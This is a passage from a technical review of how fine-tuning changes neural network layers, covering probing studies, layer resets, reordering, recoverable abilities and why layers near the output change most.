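| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Relations between entities | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

The losses are small next to the gap between BERT and an untrained network, and Merchant and colleagues concluded that there was no catastrophic forgetting. They also described the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, about ±0.7. That description fits most of the scores, but the score for semantic roles fell by 2.9 after fine-tuning on SQuAD, so a little information probably became harder to read.

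Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, reached the same conclusion about semantic classes. They tested whether probes could identify, from BERT's vectors, which of 34 classes a word belongs to in its context, for example whether "Apple" is an organisation or a food. Fine-tuning largely preserved this information. It changed the upper layers strongly for word-level tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, and less noticeably for sentence-level tasks such as recognising paraphrases.

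Zhou and Srikumar showed that a loss is likely when fine-tuning gives the same label to words that another task needs to keep apart. They probed BERT-base's last layer for the function of a preposition, roughly the kind of relation it expresses. The probe's accuracy was 87.8% before fine-tuning, 89.6% after fine-tuning on that same task and 88.5% after fine-tuning on a closely related one. It was 83.2% after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which gives every preposition the same label and so draws prepositions together. Each of the 40 function labels ended up closer to its nearest neighbour than before, which made mistakes on new examples more likely. Fine-tuning had not removed the distinctions, however, because a linear boundary could still separate the labels in the data.

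The same study found that the distances between label clusters in the upper layers kept a correlation of more than 0.5 with their original values. This measures only how the fine-tuning task's labels are arranged, and not the variation within each cluster, where much of the information unrelated to the task would be.

Probe scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with gaining or losing knowledge. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three models, including RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. One probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. After RoBERTa learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, this probe improved by an average of 5.4 points in layers 7 to 12 when it read only the special marker at the start of the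 sentence. When it read the average of all tokens, it improved by 1.7 points, and its score before fine-tuning was already about as good as the score from the marker afterwards. The larger gain is therefore weak evidence that RoBERTa learned more about word order.

Mosbach and colleagues found a likely mechanism in the attention weights. In the last three layers, the marker's attention had spread over more of the sentence, so the marker had collected more of the information that other tokens already held. A layer profile based on the marker alone would make this look like new knowledge.

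The losses are harder to explain away. After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, the word-order probe's score in RoBERTa's upper half fell by 7.2 points using the marker and by 4.9 points using the average. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information had gone or was just no longer linearly readable. The same fine-tuning lowered ALBERT's score by 5.2 points in the upper layers and 1.9 in the lower ones, although all its layers share their weights. A greater loss near the top therefore does not require a greater change to the top layers' weights.

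The more recent *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025), however, reports that BERT's layer 3 stays general after fine-tuning while layer 12 largely discards general linguistic features. It used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. This result is compatible with the high probe scores, because sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct a layer's output and so mainly capture whatever contributes most to it, whereas a trained probe can pick up a faint signal. Linguistic information may have become a minor part of layer 12's output without disappearing from it.

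### Retreat to the lower layers

Individual layers may lose their old information even if the network as a whole keeps it. Merchant and colleagues measured representational change with a method related to CKA. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens in the original model and again in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets. On Wikipedia sentences, the correlation for the MNLI model was still 0.84 at layer 11, the second-to-last. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

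Merchant and colleagues confirmed the pattern by freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning. Accuracy on MNLI fell noticeably only when the last two layers were among the frozen ones. Performance on SQuAD fell when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance fell with even fewer layers frozen. Parsing needed the deepest changes, which is odd because probes can recover a great deal of syntax from BERT before any fine-tuning. The researchers suggested that building a dependency tree takes several layers of processing, so having the syntactic information in one layer is not enough.

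The MNLI and SQuAD models also differed from the original much more on examples from their own tasks than on Wikipedia sentences. A researcher who tests a model for old information using only the new task's data may therefore overestimate how much was lost.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, tested the lower layers more directly. They took a fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and restored one layer at a time to its weights from before fine-tuning. For layers 0 to 10, this barely changed the final layer's output.

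None of these experiments traces where the old information is, but Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) did so in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* They trained linear probes for parts of speech, phrase boundaries and word meaning on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after fine-tuning on each of six tasks. BERT kept its linguistic information intact up to layer 9, except after MNLI, where the decline began between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the decline began as early as layer 5 and was much larger, with accuracy falling by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

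The network as a whole still contained the information. Durrani and colleagues ranked all of a model's neurons by how much they helped a probe for parts of speech, then trained probes on only the best or worst 5%.

| Model | Best 5%: before / after | Worst 5%: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 96.0% / 95.9% | 94.9% / 94.2% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 96.7% / 95.6% | 95.3% / 60.4% |
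| XLNet, matching questions to answers | 96.5% / 94.7% | 91.2% / 10.3% |

Before fine-tuning, even the least useful neurons gave accuracy above 90%, so copies of the information were almost everywhere in the network. Fine-tuning destroyed many of these copies in RoBERTa and XLNet but left some good ones, mostly in the lower layers.

The information survived in the lower layers, though Durrani and colleagues describe it as relocated there. If it had moved, it should have become easier to decode from some lower layer than before, but no layer of the fine-tuned RoBERTa or XLNet reached the original model's accuracy (the best were within 2%). The most useful neurons are now in the lower layers largely because the higher layers have lost theirs.

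They also describe the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa as a difference between architectures, which cannot be right because the two have nearly the same architecture. According to Mosbach and colleagues, RoBERTa was trained for longer and on more data, and it learned only masked prediction, whereas BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence follows another. The two models also have different vocabularies. The comparison shows that models with almost identical blocks can respond very differently to fine-tuning, but not that the objective is responsible, since the data and the length of training differed too. XLNet, an autoregressive model, differs from BERT in even more ways.

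The upper layers also kept more linguistic information after fine-tuning on similarity, paraphrase and entailment tasks than after fine-tuning on film reviews, question matching and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks depend more on linguistic knowledge. But those tasks also have the smallest datasets, with fewer than 10,000 training examples each, while the others have more than 60,000 each. If every run made the same number of passes through its data, the models trained on the larger datasets received many more updates, which could explain the greater loss even if the tasks require the same linguistic knowledge.

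### A rising score for the new task

While the old information retreats, the new task's labels become easiest to read near the top. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction*, measured this without training a probe. For each input, they averaged the token vectors at a layer to get a single vector h. Let m_c be the mean of these vectors for class c, let m be the mean of the class means, and let C be the number of classes. They then computed the spread within classes and between classes:

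Σ_w = average over classes of the mean of (h − m_c)(h − m_c)ᵀ

Σ_b = average over classes of (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

The hidden-state variability ratio is

ν = (1/C) trace(Σ_w Σ_b†)

where † marks the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the ordinary inverse when a matrix does not have one. A low ν means tight classes that are far apart. In one dimension, two classes with means −1 and 1 and a variance of 1 within each class have ν = 0.5. If the means move to −3 and 3 and the variance stays the same, ν falls to 0.06.

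In the 24-layer RoBERTa-large, ν was lowest at layers 10 to 15 on most of six classification tasks, and probes also did best there. On one task, detecting duplicate questions, ν accounted for 97% of the variation in probe scores between layers. After fine-tuning, ν was lower and probes did better in the higher layers, much as in the speech models.

A low ν does not show that only the label information remains. The pseudo-inverse in its formula ignores all directions in which the class means do not differ, and with C classes they can differ in at most C − 1 directions. For a two-class task such as classifying film reviews, ν therefore depends on the spread along a single direction out of RoBERTa-large's 1,024. It would be the same whether the other 1,023 held all of the old linguistic information or none of it.

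### Forgotten invariances in image models

Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, studied invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a layer's output nearly the same. They started with a 12-layer image transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned one copy to classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and another to reconstruct those pictures from the network's representation.

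To test a layer, they took 500 images and searched for a counterpart to each that looked the same to the original layer, meaning that it produced almost the same output. They fed both sets to the corresponding fine-tuned layer and computed CKA between the two sets of outputs. Then

forgetting = 1 − CKA(outputs for the images, outputs for their counterparts)

Forgetting is close to 0 if the fine-tuned layer still treats each pair as the same. For classification, forgetting was moderate in the first layers, declined until layer 5 and then rose to slightly above its starting level. For reconstruction, it rose from layer 3 onward. CKA, the usual measure, showed almost no change in the early layers when computed directly between the original and fine-tuned classifiers, so it did not detect the moderate forgetting there.

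Forgetting in this sense is almost the opposite of losing information, because a layer that forgets an invariance has begun to register a difference it used to ignore. Reconstruction should require this, since a model that redraws a cat needs the exact position of its ear, which a classifier can discard. The reverse measure, which comes closer to erasure, is how far the original layer distinguished image pairs that the fine-tuned layer treats as the same. Merlin and colleagues call this learning, because the layer has acquired a new invariance. It was higher for reconstruction than for classification in every layer, so the reconstruction model had also stopped registering more of the differences that the original model registered.

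They also looked for invariances that had moved. Write S(tuned j | original i) for how far the fine-tuned layer j shares the invariances of the original layer i. Their measure of flow from layer i to layer j is

flow = S(tuned j | original i) − S(tuned i | original i)

The invariances of layers 6 to 12 in the original model best matched those of layers 4 to 8 in the fine-tuned classifier. In the reconstruction model, the invariances of the deep layers best matched those of layers 3 to 6. Merlin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning compresses deep invariances into shallower layers, perhaps to free the later ones for new work.

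The formula can give a positive flow from layer 10 to layer 8 even when nothing has moved. This would happen if layer 8 of the original model already shared most of layer 10's invariances, and fine-tuning then changed layer 10 a great deal and layer 8 very little. Ruling this out would require subtracting S(original j | original i), the match that existed before fine-tuning. Without that term, the result may be another case of survival in the lower layers.

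### Larger language models

The rule that fine-tuning changes the top layers most applies mainly to encoders with a new head. In *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including finding names and writing summaries, with about 1,300 training documents. They then estimated how well the vectors of the original and fine-tuned models predict each other. The middle layers, about 10 to 15, differed most from the original. All five tasks required the model to write its answer as text, so it still needed its last layers to choose words.

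*Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) also points to the middle layers. It gave language models further general training on additional languages, then restored groups of layers to their old weights in steps, leaving the other layers unchanged. Restoring the middle layers recovered the most performance on a reading-comprehension test. The study thus located the harmful change by directly altering the weights, whereas most of the encoder studies inferred it from similarity scores.

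### Readable information that no longer affects the answer

Merchant and colleagues noted that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts, such as the number of words two sentences share, even though probes can still recover syntax from the models. They suggested that the linguistic information is present but that the models do not always use it in their predictions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the syntax and checking whether the answers changed. Durrani and colleagues also left such a test to future work. The test would need repeated deletion, as in Jiang's experiments.

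The clearest evidence comes from replacing the head. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) trained an image network on one task after another until its accuracy on the first was 0.000. Guessing among the old classes would score higher, so the network had presumably stopped choosing them. A new linear head, trained on the frozen network, recovered 75.7% of the original performance. Much of the information was therefore still in the network, but the old head was not turning it into correct answers.

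Heads trained on the first two blocks alone reached accuracies of 0.669 and 0.662, higher than the complete network achieved when it first learned the task. The paper infers that later training refined the early layers. However, this compares early blocks with a whole network, and heads on those blocks might have done equally well before the later training. The finding that the damage is concentrated in the late layers and the head does not depend on this inference.

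Mosbach and colleagues reattached the original word-predicting head to fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts hidden words less well. Perplexity rose during fine-tuning, and it rose more when the task was classifying film reviews than when it was judging grammaticality. They then replaced the fine-tuned layers with the original ones, starting from the top, and found that the last layers had caused most of the rise. This is the most direct evidence here about the last layers' original specialisation, and it shows that these layers no longer produce the vectors the old head needs. But a newly trained head might still have predicted the hidden words from the same vectors.

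Deliberate attempts to delete knowledge show how much depends on the layer. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) edited individual layers of Llama-3.1 to remove particular facts. It then read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which estimates what answer the model would give if it stopped at that point. Before the edit, the correct English answers received a probability of 29.4%. Editing layer 30, near the top, left this at 29.4%, but editing layer 9 reduced it to 1.5% and editing layer 16 to 2.4%. The facts also became unreadable in Hindi, although the edit had not used Hindi data. An edit near the top cannot affect the layers beneath it, so any forgetting that it produces in the output leaves the knowledge intact below. (The logit lens is a fixed way of reading a layer, and a trained probe might have found more after the edits to layers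 9 and 16.)

### Abilities that return after pruning or retraining

Jain, Kirk and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023) by choosing exactly what their models learned. They trained a small GPT-type model on strings from an artificial grammar and on tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were for the letter a and 0.1% for the letter b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b.

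In some of the fine-tuning datasets, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the number of b's right by counting the a's and adding one. On a string with four a's and nine b's, this method gives five instead of nine. Models fine-tuned on such data did fail on strings without the regularity, and they quickly stopped giving correct counts of a when asked for them. Jain and colleagues suspected that the ability to count a's was still there under a small addition, which they called a wrapper.

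They tested this by deleting the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. When the fine-tuning learning rate was one hundredth of the pre-training average, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's, while its ability to count b's declined. Deleting so few neurons seems unlikely to have built a counter from nothing. Linear probes could also recover the number of a's at much the same layers as before fine-tuning.

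In a second set-up, the team compiled a counting program into a transformer's weights, so they knew which tokens its attention should select. After fine-tuning at the low learning rate to count *b*, the model still attended to *a*. It continued to count *a* and based its new answer on the result, which means that a wrapped ability is still in use.

But probes read the number of a's less accurately when counting b had been rare in pre-training and the fine-tuning learning rate was ten times higher. Retraining on the old task restored accuracy on a within 100 to 1,000 steps if pre-training had included plenty of examples with b, but took about 3,000 steps if it had included very few. A control model that had learned to count only b needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Recovery in 3,000 steps is only a modest advantage over that if the ability to count a had merely been hidden.

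Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that had learned to include plot twists in short children's stories, which they then fine-tuned to leave the twists out. Some fine-tuning methods barely worked, leaving twists in up to 69% of stories. One method reduced the share to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen stories with twists, so it gives the fairest comparison. The table shows the share of stories with a twist as the fine-tuned and control models were trained to write twists.

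| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The control had caught up after 3,000 steps, so a late measurement would have shown only that all three models can learn to write twists. The early lead over the control indicates that something had survived. It may not have been the complete ability, since a remnant that helped the model relearn would also produce a lead.

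Work on larger models points in the same direction. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites one study in which a different prompt restored lost abilities, and another in which brief training on a few old examples reversed the forgetting. The second study calls this "spurious forgetting", a term that assumes the knowledge is intact. *SEFE* (2025) instead uses "superficial forgetting" for a similar effect, because its definition leaves open whether the knowledge survives or can return. Based on their results, Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training is a wrapper of this kind, further fine-tuning on an unrelated task could remove it by accident.

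### What each meaning has in its favour

Outright loss is the least likely of the three outcomes for a whole network after ordinary fine-tuning. It is more plausible for a single layer near the top, or when the new labels group things that the old task kept apart. High learning rates and long training also make it more likely. The results from Llama-3.1 suggest that a change in the right place can remove knowledge much more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning does.

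The evidence that specialisation moves is strong if "moves" means that the old information survives only in lower layers, as in RoBERTa and XLNet. Evidence that the information migrated between layers would be a layer that gained old information it did not have before fine-tuning. The image study comes closest to showing this, but it lacks the comparison needed to confirm it.

Disuse explains how a new head can succeed where the old one scores zero. For linguistic information in BERT, disuse is a reasonable guess but still unconfirmed. The encoder studies showed that syntax was readable, but they did not measure what the fine-tuned model did with it.

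Suppression has the best causal evidence, since pruning and retraining brought back the behaviour itself. That evidence comes mostly from small models, gentle fine-tuning and abilities the researchers had defined in advance. Suppression fits the last layers of BERT less well. None of these studies showed that pruning a few neurons from a fine-tuned BERT let it predict hidden words again, and the repair that worked was to put the original top layers back.

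## What happens when pre-trained layers are reset or reordered

Putting the pre-trained layers back after fine-tuning shows what the training changed. To find out whether those layers had helped, researchers re-initialise, or reset, some of them before fine-tuning by replacing their weights with random ones. They then fine-tune the whole network as usual and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning. If the top layers' specialisation is useless for the new task, resetting them should not reduce performance, and if it gets in the way, resetting them should improve performance.

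A probe cannot show how much a layer's weights help fine-tuning, because it reads the layer frozen, while fine-tuning changes the weights. A layer whose output is useless beforehand may still be a good starting point. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) found that probes on the first six layers of BERT-base scored near chance on three tasks. Yet keeping those layers' weights and resetting all the others gave much better results after fine-tuning than resetting everything. Resetting layers, unlike deleting them, leaves the network's size and design unchanged, so any difference must come from the starting weights.

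### The top layers of wav2vec 2.0

Pasad and colleagues suspected that the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 Base were a poor starting point for transcription. To test this, they reset the top one to three of its 12 layers, choosing the number by the error rate on a separate development set.

| Transcribed speech | Layers reset | Word error on clean recordings | Word error on harder recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
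| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0% → 44.1% | 56.7% → 51.8% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3% → 19.8% | 29.8% → 29.3% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3% → 10.9% | 20.6% → 19.4% |

With ten minutes of speech, discarding a quarter of the pre-trained transformer layers reduced errors on clean recordings by a tenth. With more speech, the gain on clean recordings was half a point or less. This smaller gain could be chance, since the table has one figure per setting, and in the Garhwali experiments the random seed alone moved the error rate by up to 1.6 points. On the harder recordings, the gain was larger with ten hours of speech than with one, so it does not shrink steadily as the amount of speech increases.

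The decline probably occurs because more labels allow more useful training. A model fine-tuned on ten minutes of speech soon starts to memorise it, so its top layers may stay close to their starting weights and never recover from bad ones. With ten hours, training can rewrite the top layers from either starting point. Pasad and colleagues did not test this explanation, but experiments on BERT, described below, support it.

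It is less clear why the reset helps. The old weights may be hard to retrain, but the new head may also get better input. Small random weights add relatively little to the residual stream, so after a reset of three layers the head initially receives something close to the output of layer 9, which is nearer to layers 6 to 8, around which linguistic information in this model peaks. *SSHR* (2023) proposes two alternatives that avoid random weights. In a 24-layer speech model, one replaces the last three layers with copies of layers 19 to 21, and the other deletes the last layers and applies the loss to the output of an earlier layer.

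*Investigating the 'Autoencoder Behavior' in Speech Self-Supervised Models* (Vielzeuf, 2024) reports that resetting the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 has become common practice. Vielzeuf considers this a waste of expensive pre-training and tried to improve HuBERT's top layers by changing how the model is pre-trained.

### Resets in BERT

The idea came from work on text. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) reset up to six of the 24 layers in BERT-large, along with a small module between the last layer and the head, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. After the usual three passes through the training data, resetting gave a higher average score on every dataset they tried.

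They also trained for longer on the same examples. The table shows four tasks with 1,000 training examples each. QNLI asks whether a passage answers a question, SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. (Scores are accuracies, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100.)

| Task | Three passes: standard → reset | Longer training: standard → reset |
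|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 52.2 → 66.4 | 67.5 → 68.8 |
| QNLI | 78.6 → 81.9 | 81.4 → 82.1 |
| SST-2 | 89.7 → 90.8 | 90.9 → 91.2 |
| CoLA | 45.9 → 47.6 | 48.8 → 48.4 |

Three passes amount to 96 updates, and the longer runs had between 200 and 3,200. On MNLI, training longer on the same labels reduced the benefit of a reset from 14.2 points to 1.3. Keeping the original top layers mostly slows BERT's training, and a model that trains for long enough makes up most of the loss. The speech result therefore probably depends on how much training the labels allow.

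Zhang and colleagues also found that the optimiser most people then used for BERT had a fault that made early updates too large. On one small dataset, 48% of runs with this optimiser did little better than guessing. They corrected the fault before testing resets, so the gains from resetting layers do not come just from compensating for it.

Researchers concluded that BERT's top layers may be overspecialised to the pre-training objective. When they reset these layers to random weights, the weights changed less during fine-tuning, which is consistent with random weights being a better starting point. But resetting more layers eventually stopped helping or made results worse, and resetting ten made the lowest layers change more.

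The benefit also varied between models. On a small entailment dataset, a reset raised RoBERTa-large's average score from 78.2 to 83.5 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 12.1 to 1.4, so much of the gain probably came from avoiding failed runs. On the same dataset, ELECTRA, which learns to spot replaced words, fell from 87.1 to 86.1 with a reset, and BART, which learns to restore damaged text, fell from 84.1 to 83.5. The models differ in architecture, data and fine-tuning settings as well as training objective, so we can't attribute the different results to their objectives alone.

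### Which layers matter depends on the task and the data

Tamkin and colleagues reset either a block of three consecutive layers or everything outside that block, at different depths in BERT-base, then fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. For QNLI, almost all of the benefit of pre-training came from the first four layers. For SST-2, resetting middle layers was especially harmful. For CoLA, the benefit was spread more evenly. Resetting a single layer made little difference, except for the first layer on CoLA. Either neighbouring layers hold much the same information, or they constrain the reset layer enough for it to relearn its function quickly. A harmless reset of one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer held nothing useful.

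With large datasets, the early layers supplied more of the benefit, perhaps because the model could learn substitutes for the later ones. With 500 examples, the pattern across layers was closer to that of the probe scores, which were near chance in the first six layers and higher in the later ones.

This seems to contradict the finding that BERT's top layers are a handicap when data are scarce, but the two results can both hold if the middle layers are valuable with little data and the top few are not. Tamkin and colleagues reset every layer above a given point, so a reset that reached halfway down also removed useful middle layers. Zhang and colleagues reset at most the top quarter of the layers and picked the best number to reset for each dataset.

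### Changing the order of layers

In a different experiment, Tamkin and colleagues kept all of BERT-base's pre-trained weights but shuffled its 12 layers at random before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled models did not do much better than one with random weights. Most of the benefit of pre-training therefore depended on how the layers work together, not just on each layer having sensible weights that would help anywhere in the network. The same orders tended to do well on all three tasks, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 over ten shuffles.

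Some layers depend less on their position than others. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer language model, without further training. Performance declined gradually as they shuffled or reversed more layers, and fastest on mathematics and reasoning. Replacing all the middle layers with the centre layer did the most damage, so the middle layers are not copies of each other. But they seem to share a format, which lets one layer use another's output. The first few layers and the last one or two have their own formats.

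Sun and colleagues saw a similar gradual decline in BERT-large, where the standard evaluation includes fine-tuning after the rearrangement. They always left some layers at each end in place, whereas Tamkin and colleagues shuffled every layer. Moving the first and last layers may therefore explain much of BERT-base's collapse. However, the two models also differ in depth, and nobody in these studies shuffled BERT-base with its ends fixed.

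In image transformers, *LayerShuffle* (2024) found that running the layers in an arbitrary order cut accuracy to below 1%. Further training with a constantly changing order made the models much more tolerant of reordering, but somewhat reduced their accuracy in the original order. Since the architecture of each block stayed the same, the dependence on order must come partly from training.

Pre-trained layers can also remain useful after a drastic rearrangement if enough training follows. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) built a model from eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, running the middle four in a loop, 32 times on average. It then trained this model and a randomly initialised copy on about 120 billion tokens. The version with Llama's weights was more accurate on every benchmark in the comparison. The advantage of pre-training lasted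 through far more training than any BERT run had, but the new training also used text prediction, so the old weights did not have to suit a different objective.

### Text and tables in small generative models

The most thorough recent reset study is *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?* by Fadlon and Bar (2026). It used two language models with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B. Three tasks used ordinary text: SST-2, the question types of TREC, and SNLI, an entailment task like MNLI. Another five used tables, such as patients' test results or bank customers' details, with each row rewritten as text. A prompt might list a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol and ask whether the patient has heart disease.

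Fadlon and Bar kept the word embeddings and the head, and reset the layers from the top down. On the text tasks, accuracy rose gradually with each pre-trained layer they kept, although accuracy on TREC levelled off earlier. On the tables, one or two pre-trained layers usually did as well as all of them, and a model with every layer reset came close. When they cut the network down to its first layer and the head, it still performed comparably to the full model on the tables.

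Pre-training did help with tables when data were limited, most of all with 128 to 512 examples. With 32 examples both versions did badly, and from about 1,000 examples the gap was small. On text, the gap was large at every size and shrank sharply only with the full training sets, the largest of which has about 549,000 examples. Fadlon and Bar suggest that table tasks depend on shallow cues, such as familiar column names and number formats, which the embeddings and first layer already capture.

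In the text results, unlike those for BERT and wav2vec 2.0, the last layers were generally worth keeping. A plausible reason is that these models, like the Mistral and Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA, still had to answer in words, so resetting their last layers forced them to relearn how to work with the original head. The study did not compare this set-up with one with a new classification head, which would test the explanation.

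One reason for caution is that a fine-tuned Llama model reached a perfect score on California house prices, so that task may be too easy to reveal a difference. The fully pre-trained models also had an advantage, because Fadlon and Bar reported the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning for them but used only full fine-tuning after a reset. This could exaggerate the gap on text, but it makes the small gap on tables more convincing. Fadlon and Bar also discarded runs in which too many answers broke the required format, so some points on the SNLI curve have only one run or none.

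Starting with pre-trained weights throughout a network can even give worse results than starting with random ones. *DiffEEG* (2026) pre-trained a model on electrical recordings of the brain to detect seizures. When fine-tuned to classify sleep stages and depression, it scored about 0.04 lower than the same model trained on those tasks from random weights.

### What else a reset changes

Resetting a layer removes what it learned in pre-training, but it can also change the size of its weights. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, isolated the effect of weight size in a small image network trained to memorise random labels. When they kept the last layer's pre-trained weights and reset everything else, the network learned a new set of random labels faster than from scratch. The last layer's weights had grown about 24-fold in pre-training, and scaling them back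 to their original size removed the benefit. The last layer had therefore helped only because its weights were large, which made the updates larger. But the benefit from the lower layers remained after rescaling.

The relative size of weights in different layers may also matter. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that it affects whether a network can both reuse its old features and refine them. Fadlon and Bar reduced the change in scale by drawing random weights with the same standard deviation as the pre-trained ones. Zhang and colleagues used BERT's original starting distribution, so some of their gain could come from the change in scale.

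A reset can also revive units that have stopped responding. Many image networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every image, its own weights receive no gradient, and it can recover only if the layers below change. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) saw this after switching tasks. They trained VGG16, an image network, on 20,000 randomly labelled pictures, then on 25,000 different ones. Pre-training sped up learning on the new task in one set-up but slowed it in another, which had a different initial weight scale and number of labels. In the second set-up, activity in the later layers fell abruptly after the switch and did not recover. Maennel and colleagues had rescaled the weights before the switch, so the weights' overall size did not cause this. In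 smaller networks, making a layer wider reduced the harm, presumably because enough working units remained.

This mechanism is less likely to explain the results for BERT and wav2vec 2.0, because their units still pass on a small gradient for most negative inputs, and the residual stream carries information past a layer that contributes little. Still, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that GPT-type models accumulated low-activity feedforward units as they lost the ability to learn from new data. Larger models lost this ability later. However, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites earlier work in which the number of such units did not reliably track how much of this ability a network had lost.

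A whole layer may also be too coarse a unit to reset, because the same layer can contain both useful and harmful weights. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) pre-trained one-layer transformers before training them to classify small images. The pre-training raised accuracy from 48% to 60%. Keeping only the weights that determine the attention pattern recovered the full benefit. Keeping those plus the input encoder and normalisation weights, and resetting the rest, gave accuracy about 3 points higher than keeping everything.

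A successful reset shows that the weights were a poor starting point for a particular task and amount of training, but not why. The top three layers of wav2vec 2.0 might be a poor start because the contrastive loss pulled them back towards the input, because they are next to the output, or because of the scale of their weights. Resetting them would lower the error rate in each case. In the VGG16 experiments, both set-ups used the same architecture and type of loss, yet the upper layers became a handicap in only one. To show that an objective is responsible, researchers would have to change it while holding the architecture, data and initial weights fixed, and see whether resetting the top layers still helped.

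## Why fine-tuning changes the layers near the output most

A top layer can be a poor starting point because of what it learned in pre-training or because it is next to the output. Either explanation could also account for the finding that BERT's top layers change most in fine-tuning. Those layers may have been specialised for the old objective and had to be rebuilt. But if layers near the loss receive the largest updates, they would change most regardless of what they had learned before.

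### Whether layers near the loss receive larger updates

Training computes gradients from the top of the network downwards. Write g_k for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer k, and J_k for the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the layer's input. Then

g_(k−1) = J_kᵀ g_k

If every layer shortens the gradient to 80% of its length, the gradient at the first layer of a 12-layer stack is less than a tenth as long as the one at the top. Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2026) proved in *LAARA* that gradients cannot grow on the way down as long as no J_k lengthens a vector. A residual layer does not guarantee this, because it copies its input to its output and adds to it, and the copy passes the gradient down at full length. Their measurements are better evidence. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a relative of BERT, with LoRA, which builds its addition to each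 weight matrix from two smaller matrices. The gradients of one smaller matrix grew almost perfectly in step with depth (correlation 0.97), and those of the other grew less regularly (0.69).

But a larger gradient does not necessarily produce a larger update. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which changes each weight by

step = η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, m and √v both shrink 100-fold and the step stays the same. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) accordingly assumes that each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The step does shrink if the gradient keeps changing sign, because m then averages out and v does not.

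Fine-tuning still updates layers unequally. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *NormTune* that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning problems changed the weights of the most-updated layer about six times as much as those of the least-updated one. When they gave the weakly updated layers higher learning rates, LoRA's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 24%. A layer with small updates may therefore still have more to learn, although part of the gain may come from faster learning overall, since only the most-updated layers kept the original rate.

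### The slope of change against depth

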